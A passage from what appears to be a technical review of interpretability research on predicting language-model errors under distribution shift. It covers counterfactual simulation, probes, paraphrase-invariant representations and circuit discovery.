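| MMLU, added option "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, ordinary | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

The remaining shifts were typing errors in PriceTag, a rephrased question in IOI, Japanese field names in RAVEL, new option labels in MMLU, and longer passages in UnlearnHP. Counterfactual simulation had the best score in 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average by about 14% over earlier methods. With longer passages, one version of the confidence score reached 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. Value probing often performed poorly, even on ordinary questions.

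These results fall far short of a practical alarm for wrong answers. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model was still right 91% of the time after the currency changed. At that accuracy, a method that flags three quarters of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones would flag about 68 errors and 228 correct answers in every 1,000. For PriceTag, a short program could also find errors much more easily by comparing the three numbers. The RAVEL results are more useful in this respect, because the hypothesis there is only that the model retrieves a country and then names it, and doesn't specify which country is right.

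### Information that a model encodes but does not use

The last-token probe and a probe of the activations that hold the checks tied for the highest score on ordinary PriceTag questions, but the last-token probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when only the currency symbol changed. A probe is a classifier, so it can learn a spurious correlation, as the film classifier did. The activations encode details of a question that play no part in the answer. For example, if the model makes more mistakes on prices with two decimal places, a probe can predict those mistakes by detecting the decimals. Detecting the decimals may no longer help once a strange currency symbol starts causing mistakes.

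Good probe accuracy shows that activations *encode* some information, but researchers have to change those activations and observe a change in the output to show that the model *uses* it. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably indicate how it will behave. Their results support this on average, but not in every case. On RAVEL, for example, a probe of activations outside the located directions scored 0.859 on ordinary questions and 0.837 with different example cities.

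A correctness probe can do poorly under distribution shift even when it is trained on the right activations. Huang and colleagues trained one on the activations that hold the PriceTag checks, and its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693 with the new currency symbol, only slightly above the last-token probe's score. Counterfactual simulation did much better on this shift because it tested how the activations affected the output. Some activations in earlier layers also strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

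Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, challenge the idea that a feature that predicts a model's behaviour must be one the model uses. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fit two rules perfectly. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the second requires the brackets to be properly nested. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the first rule, and some models classified them as valid while others did not.

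Some models had attention heads (components that select which tokens to draw on) that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on the training distribution usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some kinds had been suppressing the nesting rule. The presence of a head could therefore predict that a model would follow the rule even if the head itself suppressed it.

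This is compatible with the PriceTag results because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right, while Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule. A feature can be a good sign that a model will follow the rule without contributing to that behaviour.

Li and colleagues also found that a few models classified the test strings by their first bracket alone, which is more worrying for both approaches. These models could not have been using this rule on the training distribution, because it fails on half of the invalid strings there and the models were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models suppressed it on familiar inputs. If so, researchers could correctly identify the computation behind every in-distribution answer and still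 not know what the model will do on other inputs. Counterfactual simulation might detect that the usual computation had stopped, but it would not identify what replaced it.

### Representations that stay fixed under paraphrase

Other researchers look for stable parts of a model's representation without a hypothesis about how the model solves a particular task. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences, each based on one original sentence. For the original "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" and a sentence with a different meaning is "What is the national currency of France?" The method resembles the search for features that are invariant across environments, but uses paraphrases in place of environments.

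For each direction *v* among the activations, they compared how much the sentences moved along it when the meaning changed and when only the wording changed:

λ(*v*) = *v*ᵀ*S*(meaning)*v* / *v*ᵀ*S*(wording)*v*,

where each *S* is a matrix that summarises the movements of one kind. If the average squared movement along a direction is 9 for changes of meaning and 0.5 for paraphrases, λ is 18. The directions with the highest λ form the *invariant* part of the representation, and the rest is the *nuisance* part.

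They then swapped the invariant part between sentences in nine models and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. None of the donor sentences had been used to find the directions.

| Donor sentence | Swap the invariant part | Swap the nuisance part |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| A related sentence with a different meaning | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

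Swapping in the invariant part of a sentence from an unrelated group had an even larger effect, about 0.98. Swapping in the invariant part of a paraphrase is expected to have little effect, because the method selects directions along which paraphrases barely differ. The larger effect when the meaning changes is better evidence that the model uses these directions. But swapping the nuisance part also affects the output, even when the new part comes from a paraphrase. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the nuisance part still contains some information about meaning. The sentences were also artificial. Each group had its own set of directions, so the study did not find one invariant representation that works for all inputs.

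In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) looked for directions that many groups could share. For each of seven models, they learned 256 directions, called *atoms*, and described each change of meaning using at most 32 of them. Training rewarded atoms for reconstructing changes of meaning and penalised them for responding to paraphrases.

To test whether the models use the atoms, they took an original sentence and a version with a different meaning. They subtracted the atoms that described the difference from the changed version's activations, which should move the model's predictions back towards those for the original. They also added the atoms to the original, which should do the reverse. The measure was

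*R* = 1 − *D*(after)/*D*(before),

where *D* is the divergence from the target predictions. *R* is 1 if the intervention reaches the target and 0 if it makes no progress. The median was between 0.07 and 0.29 for subtraction and between 0.08 and 0.28 for addition. In the subtraction test, changes of the same size using other atoms had almost no effect, and neither did the right atoms with their strengths shuffled. The atoms therefore do affect the output in the expected direction, but they typically close less than a third of the gap.

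The atoms transferred fairly well to new sentences. Ahtesham and Zhong divided the atoms' response to changes of meaning by their response to paraphrases, so a ratio above 1 means the atoms responded more to meaning than to wording. On groups withheld from training, the ratio for the shared atoms was between 1.17 and 1.76 in six models and 0.96 in DeepSeek-MoE. For styles of paraphrase withheld from training, it stayed above 1 in every model. But when the change of meaning replaced one thing with another, such as "battery" with "capacitor", the ratio was only 0.49 to 0.68 in the six models with published figures, so the atoms responded less to these replacements than to rewording, even though the replacements often change the right answer. The atoms were only partly reproducible. Across training runs from the same starting point, between 24% and 47% of atoms closely matched an atom in another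 run.

Neither study tested whether its directions predict correct answers under distribution shift. A more basic problem is that the directions may not separate causal features from cues, because both methods separate meaning from wording, and many environmental features are part of the meaning. For example, a paraphrase of a film review keeps the director's name, and replacing the name changes what the review means. Both methods would therefore tend to count the name as part of the meaning, although it is only a cue.

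### The need for a correct hypothesis

Huang and colleagues' approach can make that distinction because it starts from a specific task and a hypothesis about how the model solves it. For PriceTag, the hypothesis is that the model makes two comparisons. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model diagnoses a patient or judges an essay. On MMLU, which covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers could describe only how the model picks an option from a list. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. They argue that even partial knowledge can help, as it did when they added the misleading option, and that automated tools may supply more hypotheses.

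A hypothesis that fits the data may still combine several computations. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed tasks that a model handles in different ways and applied standard methods for finding a *circuit*, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. The methods could return one combined circuit that appeared about as faithful to the model as the separate circuits. They also found evidence of different mechanisms within single tasks, and propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits.

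How well a circuit predicts errors also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, while the reverse was true of circuits made of individual neurons. Predicting errors on a task requires both properties. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues for predicting out-of-distribution behaviour from a model's internals, but describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

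*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned competition to test the approach on much harder problems. Entrants would receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They would have to predict from the model's behaviour and internals whether it will still solve the changed versions. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe of the activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty 69%, where guessing would give 50%. These results varied by about 7 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been little better than guessing.
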